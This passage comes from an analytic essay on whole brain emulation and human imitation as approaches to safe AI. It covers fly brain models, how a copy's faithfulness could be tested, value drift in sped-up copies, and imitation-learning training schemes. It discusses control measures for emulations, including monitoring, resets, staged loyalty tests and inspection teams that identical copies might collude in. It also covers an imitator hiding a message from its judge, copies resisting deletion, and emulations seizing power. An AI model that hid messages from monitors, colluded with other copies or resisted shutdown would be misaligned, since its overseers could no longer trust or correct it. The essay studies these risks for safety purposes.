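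The engineers could settle the matter by making A fire alone. Researchers can do this in animals with optogenetics, a technique that alters neurons so that light switches them on or off. Zanichelli and colleagues want researchers to combine such experiments with recordings and connectomes from the same individual worms, fish and flies. Nobody could perform such experiments on more than a tiny part of Bob's brain. For large brains, they propose learning from the small animals how a neuron's structure and chemistry predict its behaviour, then using that knowledge to estimate the missing numbers from a scan.

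One advantage of the plan is that a brain uses the same types of cell over and over. Engineers who understand one cell of a type know a good deal about the others, more than they would learn about one of Bob's letters from understanding another. But the plan assumes that a rule learned from fish, flies and perhaps mice will hold for a person, and nobody has been able to check that.

### How much detail, and how large a computer

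At a workshop in Oxford in 2007, Sandberg and Bostrom asked invited experts how much detail an emulation would need. They used a scale of eleven levels, from treating blocks of the mind as ordinary software to simulating quantum physics. For some levels, they estimated the memory and computing power needed to run a human brain at normal speed.

| Level | What the software keeps track of | Memory (terabytes) | Operations per second | When $1 million would buy the computing power |
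|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Each neuron's firing and the state of its connections | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ | 2019–2042 |
| 5 | Also voltages, currents and ion channels in separate segments of each neuron | 10,000 | 10²² | 2033–2068 |
| 6 | Also the concentrations of chemicals in each segment | 1 million | 10²⁵ | 2044–2087 |
| 8 | Also proteins and the forms they take | 100 million | 10²⁷ | 2052–2100 |
| 10 | Individual molecules | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁴³ | 2111–2201 |

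The earlier year in each range assumes that prices keep falling as fast as they had for supercomputers, and the later year assumes the slower trend for ordinary computers. These forecasts date from 2008, and Sandberg and Bostrom expected some of their complexity estimates to be off by a factor of ten.

The consensus at the workshop was that an emulation would need level 4, 5 or 6. That is a wide range, since level 6 takes ten million times as much computing as level 4. Two participants thought that less detail might do, and two thought that parts of the first emulations might need level 8 or 9. Running Bob at level 5 and a thousand times human speed would take 10²⁵ operations a second, as many as running him at level 6 and normal speed.

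In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom thought that computing power and money for scanning were most likely to hold emulation back. By 2025, the shortage of data looked more serious. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that emulating a mouse brain with simple model neurons needs about 10¹⁴ operations a second and one or two terabytes of memory. A single Blackwell Ultra, a recent AI chip, is fast enough but has only 288 gigabytes of memory, so the emulation would need four to seven of them, exchanging signals quickly. Other researchers have already run networks of nearly human size on large clusters of such chips, but those runs used simplified neurons and tested whether the computers could handle the load. Nobody had the measurements needed to make such a network match a particular person's brain.

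### A virtual fly looking for banana

The most complete models so far are of the fruit fly. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu et al., 2024) models the adult fly's brain at roughly level 4, with more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Each model neuron adds up its incoming signals and fires when the total, which decays over time, passes a threshold. The wiring comes from the connectome, and the chemical each neuron releases determines whether it excites or inhibits the neurons it signals to.

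Shiu and colleagues then switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons. The model correctly predicted which neurons respond to tastes and are needed to start feeding. It also predicted which neurons in the feeding region would make motor neurons fire, which the researchers confirmed in live flies with optogenetics. When they switched on the model's touch-sensing neurons, this activated the small circuit that flies use to groom their antennae. They had built the model from wiring and chemistry without training it to give these answers, so the results are good evidence that wiring carries a lot of information about behaviour.

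The fly results are compatible with the failure to emulate the worm. In the fly tests, researchers mostly checked where a strong signal goes in the first moments after it enters the brain, and a map of the connections should be most useful for predicting this. Emulating an animal's continuing activity also requires getting its rhythms, moods and memories right.

In the same year, Lappalainen and colleagues modelled the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. They took the wiring of 64 cell types from the connectome and set the unknown properties of the cells and connections by training the network to perform a visual task. The model's predictions of neural activity matched recordings across dozens of experiments, even though the training had used no neural recordings. However, it models fly vision in general rather than the vision of a particular fly.

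An emulated brain also needs a body and surroundings. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an adequate body, which gives the brain enough of the right signals to work with, from a convincing one that feels like the original. They estimate that simulating a human body takes about 10¹⁴ operations a second and convincing surroundings a few times that, both negligible compared with simulating the brain itself. The surroundings needn't be perfect, since people fail to notice objects changing length by 20% when they aren't paying attention. But they warn that a merely adequate world might feel confining, and that a new emulation may have to learn to use its body. The engineers who wrote to copy 7 would have to choose its body and surroundings before they knew what they were testing.

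The March 2026 announcement came from Eon Systems, a company that wants to emulate brains. In its video, a virtual fly walks towards pieces of banana, stops to clean dust off itself, and eats. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the company connected the brain model from Shiu and colleagues to an existing model of a fly's body with 87 joints. Events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons in the brain model. In a repeating cycle, the brain model runs for 15 milliseconds, the software turns the activity of a few chosen neurons into commands such as "turn" or "groom", and the body moves for 15 milliseconds.

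Controllers in the body model move the legs of Eon's fly. Engineers had already trained them, by imitation learning, to walk and groom like a fly, and the brain model only selects what they do next. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord do the controllers' work, and Eon's fly has none of them. The essay *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* (2026) argues that a short script could replace the brain model and the video would look much the same. The script would make the fly groom when it met dust, feed when it met sugar, and otherwise walk forward. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* goes further and says that even a random signal could produce fly-like behaviour, because the controllers turn bad commands into coordinated steps.

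These criticisms of the claim seem right to me, and Eon concedes most of the facts behind them in its own explanation. It says that it chose some of the links between brain and body by hand, that the activity of the visual system is "somewhat decorative", and that the model largely lacks learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger. But Eon's chief executive had already written "We’ve uploaded a fruit fly" on social media. According to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, Kenneth Hayworth, who advises Eon, had told the company not to say so without very good evidence.

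The demonstration does illustrate a risk for larger emulations. Most of what a viewer sees comes from controllers that imitate a fly's movements, so if the simulated fly lost a leg, its gait would depend on how the controllers extrapolate, not on how a real fly would cope. Repeating the demonstration with the brain's connections shuffled would show how much the wiring contributes.

Forecasts for a real fly emulation differ. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* predicts the first emulations of simple animals, such as flies or fish larvae, within years, while the critical essay reports that much of the fly neuroscience community had thought an uploaded fly was decades away. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates that a human emulation is a few decades away.

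### Checking the parts or checking the whole

Forecasts like these are hard to compare because the field has no agreed test of success. Sandberg and Bostrom would count a copy as an emulation of a particular person if its activity were more like that person's than like anyone else's. That is a weak standard for safety, since a copy could be more like Bob than like anyone else and still lack his patience.

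Yudkowsky (2016), in *Faithful simulation*, considers how one might tell a powerful AI to scan a person and run a copy that isn't insane. He worries that a slight, systematic error in how the software handles serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain, could turn the copy into a psychopath. He would like engineers to check that individual neurons and synapses, and perhaps groups as large as two neighbouring columns of cortex, behave correctly. If they do, the whole brain should too. Checking locally also avoids running millions of trial people for ten seconds each and then deleting them, which might amount to killing them.

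But he warns that a local check can miss errors that all go in the same direction. Suppose a neuron has 10,000 incoming connections and a model gets the strength of each one wrong by 0.1%. If the errors are randomly too high or too low, they mostly cancel, and the total error is typically √10,000 × 0.1%, or a tenth of one connection. If they are all too high, the total is 10,000 × 0.1%, or ten whole connections. Both models would pass a test that allows errors of up to 0.1% per connection. Over the 100 trillion connections of a human brain, errors in one direction add up to ten million times as much as random ones.

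An emulation's errors may well usually run in one direction. Engineers will write one model for each type of synapse and use it for every synapse of that type, so a mistake in the serotonin model will appear at every serotonin synapse with the same sign. They could also measure totals, such as the serotonin released across a region, but they would have to know which totals matter.

Commenting under Yudkowsky's article, Paul Christiano proposed a standard for the whole system, that it should be hard to tell the model from the original by their inputs and outputs. A judge about as capable as the model's builder would try to find a difference. If δ is the total variation distance between the model's replies and Bob's on the questions asked, the best possible judge of a single reply is right with probability

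½ + δ/2.

If the model always goes wrong on one question in 10,000 and otherwise matches Bob exactly, a judge who picks a question at random is right only 50.005% of the time. Christiano's standard improves on comparing the model with old letters because a good judge would look for the bad question. He thought a powerful judge could probably learn to detect any difference that mattered, but he expected Yudkowsky to think this far too hard to rely on.

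The judge still needs Bob's reply for comparison, so even a clever judge can only test situations that the living Bob can be in. This brings back the imitator's problem. Bob takes the message to copy 7 as a joke, and an imitator trained on him does the same and passes. A faithful emulation that receives only text may reply quite differently and fail. The engineers could give it a simulated desk and hands so that it answers as Bob does, but they would then be testing it in Bob's situation rather than its own.

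Christiano also considered letting the judge see simulated measurements of the copy's brain, but doubted that this would help much. The Carboncopies Foundation gives internal evidence far more weight. It wants to know whether the model's neurons fire in the same patterns as a living fly's, including when the fly isn't doing a task. Internal evidence seems more useful for unfamiliar situations, because it bears on how the copy produces its answers. It isn't a guarantee either, because months of strain as a fast copy might push Bob's neurons into chemical conditions that nobody had measured.

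### Learning from brain recordings

Some researchers would use brain data without copying anybody's brain. Gwern Branwen (2018), in *WBE and DRL*, calls this a middle way between emulation and ordinary machine learning. Engineers would show a set of pictures to many people, record their brain activity, and train a network to produce similar activity when given the same pictures. They would repeat this with more people and pictures, hoping the network learns what human brains have in common. Simpler versions use eye tracking, so that a system learning to drive doesn't have to work out for itself which parts of the road matter.

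Branwen aims for an average brain, so this wouldn't preserve Bob's character. He also said these methods weren't setting records, but found it interesting that they worked at all. The recordings he had in mind come mostly from scanners and electrodes outside the skull, which can't pick out single neurons. They add useful evidence about how people process what they see, but a network could match such coarse measurements in many ways, just as it could Bob's letters.

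Finer recordings might do better. Suppose engineers trained a network on the activity of single neurons in the visual cortex of mice watching natural videos, then tested it on pictures of random noise, which it had not seen in training. Correct predictions of the neurons' responses would be encouraging, because the network would have extrapolated to images visibly different from the videos. But the engineers could check those predictions only by showing the noise to mice, and responses in the visual cortex are very different from decisions about what to do with power.

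### A copy that is accurate for thirty seconds

Engineers who try to build a true emulation may end up in this middle ground too. They will not be able to measure everything in Bob's brain, and the obvious solution is to replace each unknown part with an adjustable component and train it until the whole system gives the right results. Lappalainen and colleagues did this with the unknown numbers in their model of fly vision.

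Each component fitted in this way weakens the argument for trusting the emulation. The argument is that the software runs Bob's own F, so it responds to a new situation for the same reasons he would. Suppose the engineers have measured part of F and trained the rest on recordings. As in behavioural cloning, the training constrains the fitted part only in the states that occurred in the recordings. In other states, its behaviour depends on the training procedure. Rewarding the system for competence weakens the argument further, because it is much easier to find a component that works than to find the one Bob has.

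An emulation is most likely to go wrong in how it learns. The electrical signals in a brain are fast and comparatively easy to measure, whereas the changes that store experience involve genes, proteins and the growth of new connections over hours or days. Engineers might copy the signals well but approximate the slower changes with a fitted learning rule. The emulation could then behave just like Bob for thirty seconds before drifting, as the rule changed its connections in ways that his own brain would not have.

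A test could miss this kind of error. Suppose the fitted rule makes one of Bob's habits, such as trusting his own judgement over other people's, 0.1% stronger per day than it should be. After thirty seconds the error is less than one part in a million. After a subjective year the habit is 1.44 times as strong as it should be, and after ten years it is 38 times as strong. At a thousand times human speed, those ten years take less than four days. Leaving out the slow changes would avoid the drift, but Bob would then have no lasting memory and could never get past the first chapter of the textbook.

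One reply is that an emulation doesn't need to include every molecule, only what the molecules do for the brain's computation. This idea, called scale separation, is probably true to some extent. But researchers still have to find out which details can be left out, and learning depends on the slow processes they understand least.

Fitted parts also differ widely. If engineers know the equation for a synapse and fit its strength using experiments that switch neurons on and off, they have little room for error. If they replace a whole region with a trained network because the finished system then talks like Bob, they have built an imitator in that region. Most real projects would fall between these. How far to trust one would depend on how much of its behaviour in the new situation relies on the fitted parts, and on whether anyone had compared it with a living brain for long enough. A fair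 trial might run an emulated mouse beside the real one for a month, in cages new to both, starting from the recordings made before the scan.

Because scanning kills the animal, researchers would in practice have to compare the emulation with the animal's littermates. That comparison could show that the emulation uses a learning rule no mouse has, but not that it has lost the scanned mouse's particular habits. Researchers can't yet run even this test on the fly models, because the models hardly learn at all.

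## Whether a faithful emulation would stay safe when copied and sped up

If the engineers overcome all these difficulties and their software runs Bob's own F, including the slow changes, it will reply to the message to copy 7 as Bob would if he really were copy 7. That reply may still be unsafe, because no human has ever had copies or lived for a thousand years, and Bob himself may cope badly with either.

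Copying and speed also turn small risks into large ones. Suppose Bob has only a one in a thousand chance each year of going seriously wrong, perhaps through a breakdown or a growing taste for power. Over a forty-year career, the risk is about 4%. A thousand copies running at a thousand times his speed would together live through a million years in one calendar year. At the same rate, they would have about a thousand such failures, or nearly three a day. The rate might well be higher in conditions that Bob's life never prepared him for.

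### Human values outside their usual range

Wei Dai thinks AI safety researchers should be as suspicious of people as they are of trained networks. Evolution and upbringing fitted our sense of right and wrong to a narrow range of situations, and Dai suspects it becomes nearly arbitrary outside that range. In his example, you are playing a game on a very powerful computer, discover that it has accidentally evolved creatures that seem sentient, and have to decide whether you may switch it off. Leaving it on could also be wrong, because it would keep using resources that might do more good elsewhere.

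Other researchers answered that people can also reason explicitly, and that this has served them well in environments very different from their ancestors'. Dai agrees that feeling and reasoning can check each other. If someone's theory of society implied that a class of people should be killed, revulsion might stop them from acting on it. But the two can also fail together, as when someone wants a conclusion and finds arguments for it, and cults show that a skilled persuader can overcome both.

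A copy of Bob could go wrong in ordinary human ways. He might be miserable because, at a thousand times human speed, a ten-minute phone call with his wife would feel to him like a week, leaving him with only other emulations for company. He might also come to enjoy power, since his honesty has only been tested in an office where somebody could catch him. The copies might quarrel because they are so alike. If Bob has a daughter, all thousand copies would remember her and want to bring her up, though only the original lives with her.

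Dai has suggested keeping emulations in a familiar and supportive virtual environment, with other people to talk to, and letting them face strange situations only when they are ready. Engineers could run a whole village at the same speed so that Bob wasn't lonely. One objection is that comfortable people may misjudge hardship. The journalist Christopher Hitchens thought waterboarding was an acceptable interrogation technique, but quickly changed his mind after undergoing it. A sheltered emulation could also choose such an experience, but only if it realised that it was missing something. Sheltering Bob would also be hard if his job were to manage a thousand copies of himself.

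### Running the researchers faster

Even so, a mind with familiar human failings may be safer than an AI whose failings nobody understands. David Dalrymple, known as davidad, has presented a plan to emulate people who work on alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the goals we want them to have, and then run the emulations faster. He thought that, with unlimited funding, the plan might produce emulations of people before 2040. *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?* (2023) is a written dialogue about the plan between davidad, Anders Sandberg, Lisa Thiergart and the organiser, who writes as jacobjacob.

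Most of the cost comes from the microscopes. A human brain is about 1,400 cubic centimetres. Expanding slices of it to 11 times their size in each direction would leave about 1.9 cubic metres to photograph. A suitable microscope photographs 10⁻¹⁴ cubic metres a second, so finishing in ten years would take about 600,000 of them. At $200,000 each, they would cost $120 billion. X-ray scanning might cost only $3 billion, but it probably can't show which proteins are in each cell's membrane. Davidad thought it about 70% likely that measuring those proteins would be a serious obstacle.

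Davidad argued that an emulation could ignore most of the brain's other chemistry because people react quickly. Chemicals diffuse too slowly to take part in a fast reaction, except across the tiny gaps between neurons, so the rest of the process must be electrical. Several commenters objected that research takes anything from minutes to years, and that the connections in a researcher's brain change over that time. Davidad replied that emulations made by any process he knew of would probably be unable to learn or form memories.

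The commenters disagreed about how much that would matter. One guessed that an emulation of an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, scanned on the way into the exam, would do about as well as the student. Another thought this possible, because most of the learning would have happened in the months before. But that commenter expected an emulation of the physicist Edward Witten to write no groundbreaking papers if it couldn't build new knowledge on top of new knowledge. Davidad thought such emulations might still be enough if people can split hard problems into small pieces that a newcomer can solve (factored cognition), but he was very unsure that they can.

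Without lasting memory, such an emulation would at least keep its character. Restoring plasticity would give engineers the researcher they wanted, but its character could then change.

It is also unclear whether faster researchers would succeed. One commenter expected that ordinary alignment researchers given a hundred years would settle on a plausible-sounding non-solution that kills everyone. Another thought a hundred years would be enough if the problem has a solution at all. A third doubted that the rest of the world would adopt whatever the emulations came up with. Extra time helps if researchers find and correct their own mistakes, but not if they all share a blind spot, and copies of one researcher would start with the same blind spots. Davidad said he didn't think the plan would save the world even if the emulations had working plasticity, which was partly why he was no longer pursuing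 it.

Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, was more hopeful. She did not expect a world of emulations to last, because emulated researchers could design other kinds of AI faster than living researchers could. But such a world might give them time to design those AIs carefully. If the leading project is four years ahead of its rivals and runs its emulations at a thousand times human speed, it has four thousand subjective years for safety work. Computers would also seem a thousand times slower to the emulations, so they could more easily keep track of the AI programs they were testing. But an experiment that took a day would seem to them to take almost three years.

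### Whether a copy would care about its original

In *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, Wyeth argues that an emulation would probably be loyal to the person it came from. He expects that an emulation of him would feel sentimental about the original Wyeth, even if it ran much faster, and that both would still want to protect his family and find out whether P = NP.

Wyeth separates two claims. Weak upload sufficiency is the claim that a typical emulation cares at least a little about its original. If such an emulation came to control the world, it would protect the original, try to improve her life, and not want any successor it built to harm her. He is confident of this for emulations with a comfortable environment and secure hardware. Strong upload sufficiency is the claim that an emulation and its original can be almost perfectly aligned, even to the point where the emulation acts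 purely to fulfill the original's wishes. He thinks this is roughly true of some people but not all.

Wyeth allows for several exceptions. Engineers could drive an emulation insane by running it 10,000 times faster than everything around it, or turn it against its original by torture. An emulation that had to work constantly for no reward might try to take over the original's life. He also expects a copy to diverge from its original over time, until strong sufficiency becomes weak sufficiency, or perhaps something worse.

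A commenter whose own values had changed in ten years objected that a sped-up copy's values would change much sooner. Wyeth answered that people usually endorse the ways their values have changed, and that he feels protective towards his younger self. The commenter thought this was mostly a tautology, since we naturally judge our present values by those same values. He could easily imagine a version of himself, after hundreds of years, that he would find horrifying. Wyeth replied that adults are much more stable than children.

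Both could be right about a human lifetime, yet the result could be very different over a longer one. Suppose that each decade Bob keeps 95% of the values he held in the decade before, and that he approves of every change. After fifty years, he still has 77% of his original values, but after a thousand years he has less than 1%. Running at a thousand times human speed, he would live through those thousand years in one calendar year.

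Even a copy that never drifted from the original might be dangerous to other people. Weak upload sufficiency protects the original, and perhaps the people she loves, but everyone else would depend on her goodwill towards strangers. Another commenter described a charming chief executive who seemed to place no moral value on other people, and religious leaders who wanted to punish anyone who disagreed with them. A perfect emulation of such a person would have the same aims. Wyeth proposes emulating more than ten people, and eventually perhaps everyone, so that the decent ones can band together and enforce norms, as decent people do now.

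That requires the first few to share their power. Dai asked why they would emulate anyone else once they had it. He also feared what someone might do with the resources of whole stars. Wyeth suggested choosing the first people for their philosophical competence, but Dai pointed out that such a group would contain far more atheists than the public does, and that many people would oppose the project for that reason. Volunteers would be unusual in any case, because the scan kills them. In the dialogue on davidad's plan, one commenter expected fanatics to volunteer, while others expected dying people or the sort of brave and sane people who become astronauts.

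Emulations could also be victims. Another of Wyeth's critics worried that people would run private servers full of emulations and do whatever they liked to them. Citizens of a democracy could rise up against their government, which gives it some reason to respect them, but emulations on a private server couldn't do this to the people running it. Wyeth hopes that careful early emulations would shape laws and culture before this happened.

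### A workforce made from one man

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes ways of keeping a thousand Bobs stable that no employer has ever had. Managers could save a copy of Bob when he is rested and cheerful, then run copies of that file in staged situations and monitor their software directly to learn how loyal they are. Every later copy from the same file would start with the same motives. After a short period of work, the managers could delete each copy and start a fresh one, before experience has changed him.

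This works best if the copies accept it. Shulman calls a group of related emulations a superorganism if its members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. Some people might choose to join one. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that you would survive if a machine destroyed your body and built an identical one elsewhere. Somebody with that view might think deletion no worse than forgetting an evening. Others might see deletion as death but accept it, as soldiers do, if another copy carried on their work.

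Resets have the same drawback as a missing memory, because each one erases what Bob has learned since the managers saved him. They could save him again after he has studied a new subject, but then they would also save any other changes the study caused in him, and they would have to test him again.

The economist Robin Hanson made a related objection in *Shulman On Superorgs*. Copies that do different jobs learn different things, and there may be no way to merge them back into one mind, so a group that kept returning to a single saved copy would innovate less. Hanson also doubted that shared values would hold a very large group together. Teams and firms share values more than nations do. Evolution has already made people fairly good at loyalty, so making them more loyal might make them less mentally agile. He would rely mostly on property, contracts and trade, and each copy would agree to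 the terms of its life before it was created.

Copies can also check one another, but identical copies do this poorly because they tend to make the same decisions. Suppose three inspectors watch a laboratory, and each has a 1% chance of agreeing to hide a violation. If they decide independently, the chance that all three agree is one in a million. If they are fresh copies of Bob facing the same temptation, the chance stays close to 1%. For treaties between rival groups, Shulman proposes mixed teams with a copy from each group. All the members would see the same sensor feeds, and each could raise the alarm alone. They could send only short public messages, which would leave little room for secret codes. Regular resets would keep them from bringing back what they had learned about the other side.

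These methods would keep a bad character as stable as a good one. A ruler could fill an army and a police force with copies of one loyal officer and assign a copy to watch every citizen. Shulman thinks such a force could uphold a liberal constitution or make a tyranny permanent. Competition might also favour groups that take more risks with their emulations. If anyone can copy workers, wages fall towards the cost of running the hardware, and a group with a slightly more productive version of Bob can outbid the rest. Shulman expects this to push groups into risky alterations that raise output but do some damage to sanity or values. After enough rounds, the winning versions might barely resemble Bob. He therefore wants people to choose and test the earliest emulations very carefully, hoping that those emulations could then cooperate to restrain the competition.

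### What the engineers would owe a copy

Nearly all these precautions would be serious wrongs if engineers imposed them on a living person. Bradley and Saad develop this point in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) with the story of Emma, an emulation that a company builds from brain scans of thousands of volunteers. The company tests and adjusts her for some ten million subjective years before limited release, and for about ten billion more in groups of copies. Bradley and Saad find ten kinds of wrong in her treatment, several of which come directly from measures like Shulman's.

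| Measure | Purpose | Possible wrong to the emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Staging a chance to seize power | To see what she would do | Deception |
| Staging a bereavement or betrayal | To see whether her goals survive it | Infliction of suffering |
| Reading her thoughts | To detect disloyalty | Surveillance |
| Rewriting her motives | To remove dangerous goals | Brainwashing |
| Keeping her in a closed virtual world | To prevent escape | Confinement |
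| Deleting her | To discard a failed or ageing version | Destruction |

The company might plead self-defence, but Bradley and Saad answer that it created the danger by creating Emma. The company might also try to compensate her for the harm with a great deal of pleasure. They reply that doing somebody a favour doesn't entitle you to punch them, and that giving pleasure to a later Emma doesn't compensate an earlier one whom the company has deleted. They don't claim that ethical treatment is impossible, but they want developers to delay such systems until these problems are resolved.

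All this assumes that Emma has experiences that matter morally. Engineers couldn't settle that by asking a faithful copy of Bob, because he would say he was conscious either way. If they can't rule out that he is conscious, pausing him is better than deleting him, because they can restart him from the same moment. A reset that erases ten subjective years of memories destroys the man who had them, while one that erases an hour takes very little from him.

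Bob could agree to all this before the scan, and his consent would mean more than Emma's because nobody had rewritten his motives. But a copy who faces deletion may change his mind. The engineers would then have to either respect his refusal and lose the protection that resets gave them, or delete him without his consent.

### The partial brains along the way

Some people who would welcome a true emulation still think nobody should work towards one. They expect researchers to emulate some of the brain's abilities long before they can emulate a person. AI developers would take the useful parts, such as a learning rule that lets people master a subject from a few examples, and build them into systems that have none of Bob's decency. A mind can be powerful with only some of the brain's mechanisms, but it may need nearly all of them to care about people as Bob does. On this view, solving anywhere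 from 5% to 95% of the problem of emulating a brain would make the world more dangerous.

How strong this argument is depends on the odds. Suppose that a complete emulation would lower the chance of an AI catastrophe by 20 percentage points and a project that stalled partway would raise it by 2. If p is the chance of completing the project, it does more good than harm only if

20p > 2(1 − p),

which means that p must exceed about 9%. If partial results would raise the risk by 10 points instead, p must exceed 33%. Nobody knows the real numbers, but a project that needs hundreds of thousands of microscopes and a much better understanding of how neurons learn could easily fall short of either figure.

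A project could try to keep its results secret, but it would need many specialists for many years, and some of them would leave with what they knew. It could try to copy a brain without understanding it, but engineers would still have to build and test models of neurons, and a tool that can copy a whole brain can also copy a useful part of one. Leaving out the learning rules would keep the most dangerous knowledge from spreading, but then Bob couldn't learn.

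Neuroscience has contributed fairly little to recent AI, which might suggest that developers wouldn't gain much from partial emulations either. Opponents of emulation research reply that neuroscientists don't yet understand the brain well enough to offer AI developers much. If somebody else had already extracted the brain's learning algorithms, an emulation project would reveal fewer dangerous secrets, and the case for racing to finish it would be stronger.

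Salamon saw a version of this problem too. Emulation needs fast hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience, and progress in any of them could also bring brain-like AI sooner. She thought computational neuroscience was the most likely bottleneck and the easiest of the three to spend more money on. But it is also the field where researchers would work out the learning rules that AI developers would most like to have.

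Steven Byrnes, who doubts that imitators can learn as people do, argued in 2023 that mapping connectomes looks good from the standpoint of AI risk, because researchers can do it without trying to reverse-engineer the brain's learning algorithm. A map of a person's brain consists mostly of facts about that person, which are essential for emulating them but of little use to a company that wants a more capable AI. But a map alone is not a working emulation, and in another post that year Byrnes was pessimistic about emulating anyone without reverse-engineering the brain. If he is right on both points, mapping is a fairly safe way to make progress, but someone would still have to work out the learning algorithm before anyone could use the map to emulate a person.

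## Proposals that use imitation of people as the training target

Nobody can emulate Bob's brain yet, so researchers who want an AI to act like him have looked for better ways to imitate him. Plain behavioural cloning doesn't determine what the imitator does in situations where Bob's record contains no examples. The main proposals change either what the model copies or the circumstances in which people supply the examples, so that the model less often has to act in situations the examples don't cover.

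### A robot that can only stack blocks slowly

In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, Paul Christiano considers a "copycat", an agent that predicts what its user would do and does it. Its appeal is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do". Christiano thinks the idea is better than it first appears. The user, Bob, can't be in a robot's situation, but he can operate the robot by remote control, and the model can learn to predict his commands from the robot's sensors. If Bob is clumsy with the controls, the engineers can give him a second AI that handles basic motions and train the robot on what Bob and that AI do together.

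Christiano objects that a real machine can't match a person exactly. Suppose Bob is teaching a robot to stack blocks. In 95% of trials he succeeds in about three seconds, and in the other 5% the pile collapses after the second block. The robot can also stack the blocks, but it needs ten seconds. Since it can copy Bob's failures almost exactly but can't match the speed of his successes, it imitates him best, by the usual measures, if it fails every time.

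| | Robot always stacks slowly | Robot always fails |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of doing what Bob does on a given trial | 0 | 5% |
| KL(robot‖Bob) | Infinite | About 3.0 nats |
| Confidence of a judge who sees one trial, half of which are the robot's | 100% | About 95% |
| Piles completed | All | None |

Behavioural cloning minimises the divergence in the other direction, KL(Bob‖robot), but this doesn't help. Suppose the robot can manage a three-second stack with a probability of at most 0.001. Its loss is then lowest if it fails the other 99.9% of the time, because Bob never stacked slowly and so a slow success doesn't reduce the loss.

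The engineers want the robot to stack the blocks slowly and successfully, which Bob never demonstrates. Christiano concludes that they have no guarantee that the robot will only do what Bob would do, and shouldn't want one. This also counts against the cautious base policy that Cohen, Bengio and colleagues proposed, because that policy prevents an optimizer from doing anything Bob would never do, including stacking the blocks slowly.

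Christiano's fallback is to maximise something, such as a rater's score for how well each action reproduces the intended behaviour. That brings back an optimiser, which imitation was supposed to avoid. Cohen was less troubled by the example. He thought a good approximation to ideal prediction would learn as much as it could of what a person does, and that anyone who wanted the robot simply to finish the job wanted some other kind of safe AI. His answer doesn't address what the imitator does when it can't learn to do what Bob does.

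### Meeting the machine halfway

Christiano's own remedy is to have Bob change how he does the task. He had also been considering agents that choose the action their user would approve of most. He thought approval suited weak systems, which can't fool the user, and imitation suited systems strong enough to copy people well. A practical system might be in between, able to manipulate Bob but unable to imitate him.

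Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* describes a game for such a system. In each round, Bob and the robot both attempt the task, and a judge network guesses which attempt is whose. The robot tries to pass for Bob, and Bob tries to pass for the robot but must always succeed at the task. In the blocks example, the robot can no longer pass for Bob by failing, because Bob never fails. Bob notices that the judge recognises him by his speed, so he slows down to ten seconds. The robot can match this slower demonstration, and the judge can then do no better than chance.

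This teaches the robot only the "intersection" of its abilities and Bob's, which may be far less than either can do alone. If Bob can move only by walking and the robot only by crawling, the intersection includes no way to move. More exactly, the game fails when the judge can sort all the ways of doing the task into two groups, where the robot can't find any in the first and Bob can't find any in the second.

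Once the robot is at work, it mostly acts alone. Sometimes, at random or because another program flags a possible error, the system pauses before carrying out the robot's action. Bob studies the situation without seeing that action and chooses one that he endorses and that the judge might take for the robot's. The judge then compares the two. This approach is related to the query-based methods and shares their difficulty with speed. It also depends on the judge being good enough to detect when the robot does something harmful that Bob wouldn't do.

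Cohen thought the scheme might combine the worst of both approaches, or at best do no better than imitation. It probably doesn't make a system more powerful than a good imitator, but it does solve the blocks problem, which plain imitation doesn't. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* suggests that something similar happens implicitly in ordinary imitation learning, through researchers' choice of tasks to demonstrate. *Imitation and justification* is more cautious, since imitating a person may be harder than solving the problem itself, and it is unclear how often the person's help would be enough. For example, Bob can move his hands more slowly to suit a robot, but he can't put himself in the situation of a system that is one of a thousand copies.

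### Hidden messages and typing errors

The researcher Jessica Taylor worked on how to train and score imitators whose answers are long and complicated. Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* compares two methods. In adversarial training, the imitator is rewarded when a second network, trained to distinguish its answers from a person's, misclassifies them as the person's. In retrodiction, the imitator produces a probability distribution over answers and scores higher the more probability it gave to the person's actual answer. Behavioural cloning with log loss is a simple form of retrodiction.

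The two methods miss different faults. Suppose Bob solves every Sudoku puzzle he receives. The judge network can easily check a completed grid, so an imitator that can't solve the puzzles fails visibly. Retrodiction makes it harder to tell how bad a model is. A log loss of 500 bits on one of Bob's letters might be excellent or terrible, because nobody knows how unpredictable his letters are.

Suppose that people send in photographs of cat drawings, and the imitator sends similar photographs with a 20-bit message hidden in the exact shades of the pixels. If the judge network can't detect the message, adversarial training does nothing to remove it. Retrodiction removes it even then, because a model that always includes its message gives zero probability to photographs without it. Only about one genuine photograph in a million would contain the message by chance, so the first genuine photograph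 in the data would almost certainly give the model an infinite loss.

Retrodiction requires computing probabilities, which may be much harder than producing answers, as with the web page of prime factors. Taylor found no guarantee that an efficient imitator could also show that it had given Bob's answers a high probability.

Either way, the imitator tries to match everything about Bob, including his typing errors. In *Selective similarity metrics for imitation*, Taylor (writing as jessicat, 2016) considered scoring some aspects more heavily than others. One way is to match only certain averages. If Bob answers questions with numbers, a model could learn the mean and variance of his answers and draw its own from a bell curve that matches them. But suppose Bob answers 10 half the time and 100 the other half. The bell curve has a mean of 55 and a standard deviation of 45, so most of the model's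 answers are numbers Bob never gives, and about one in nine is negative.

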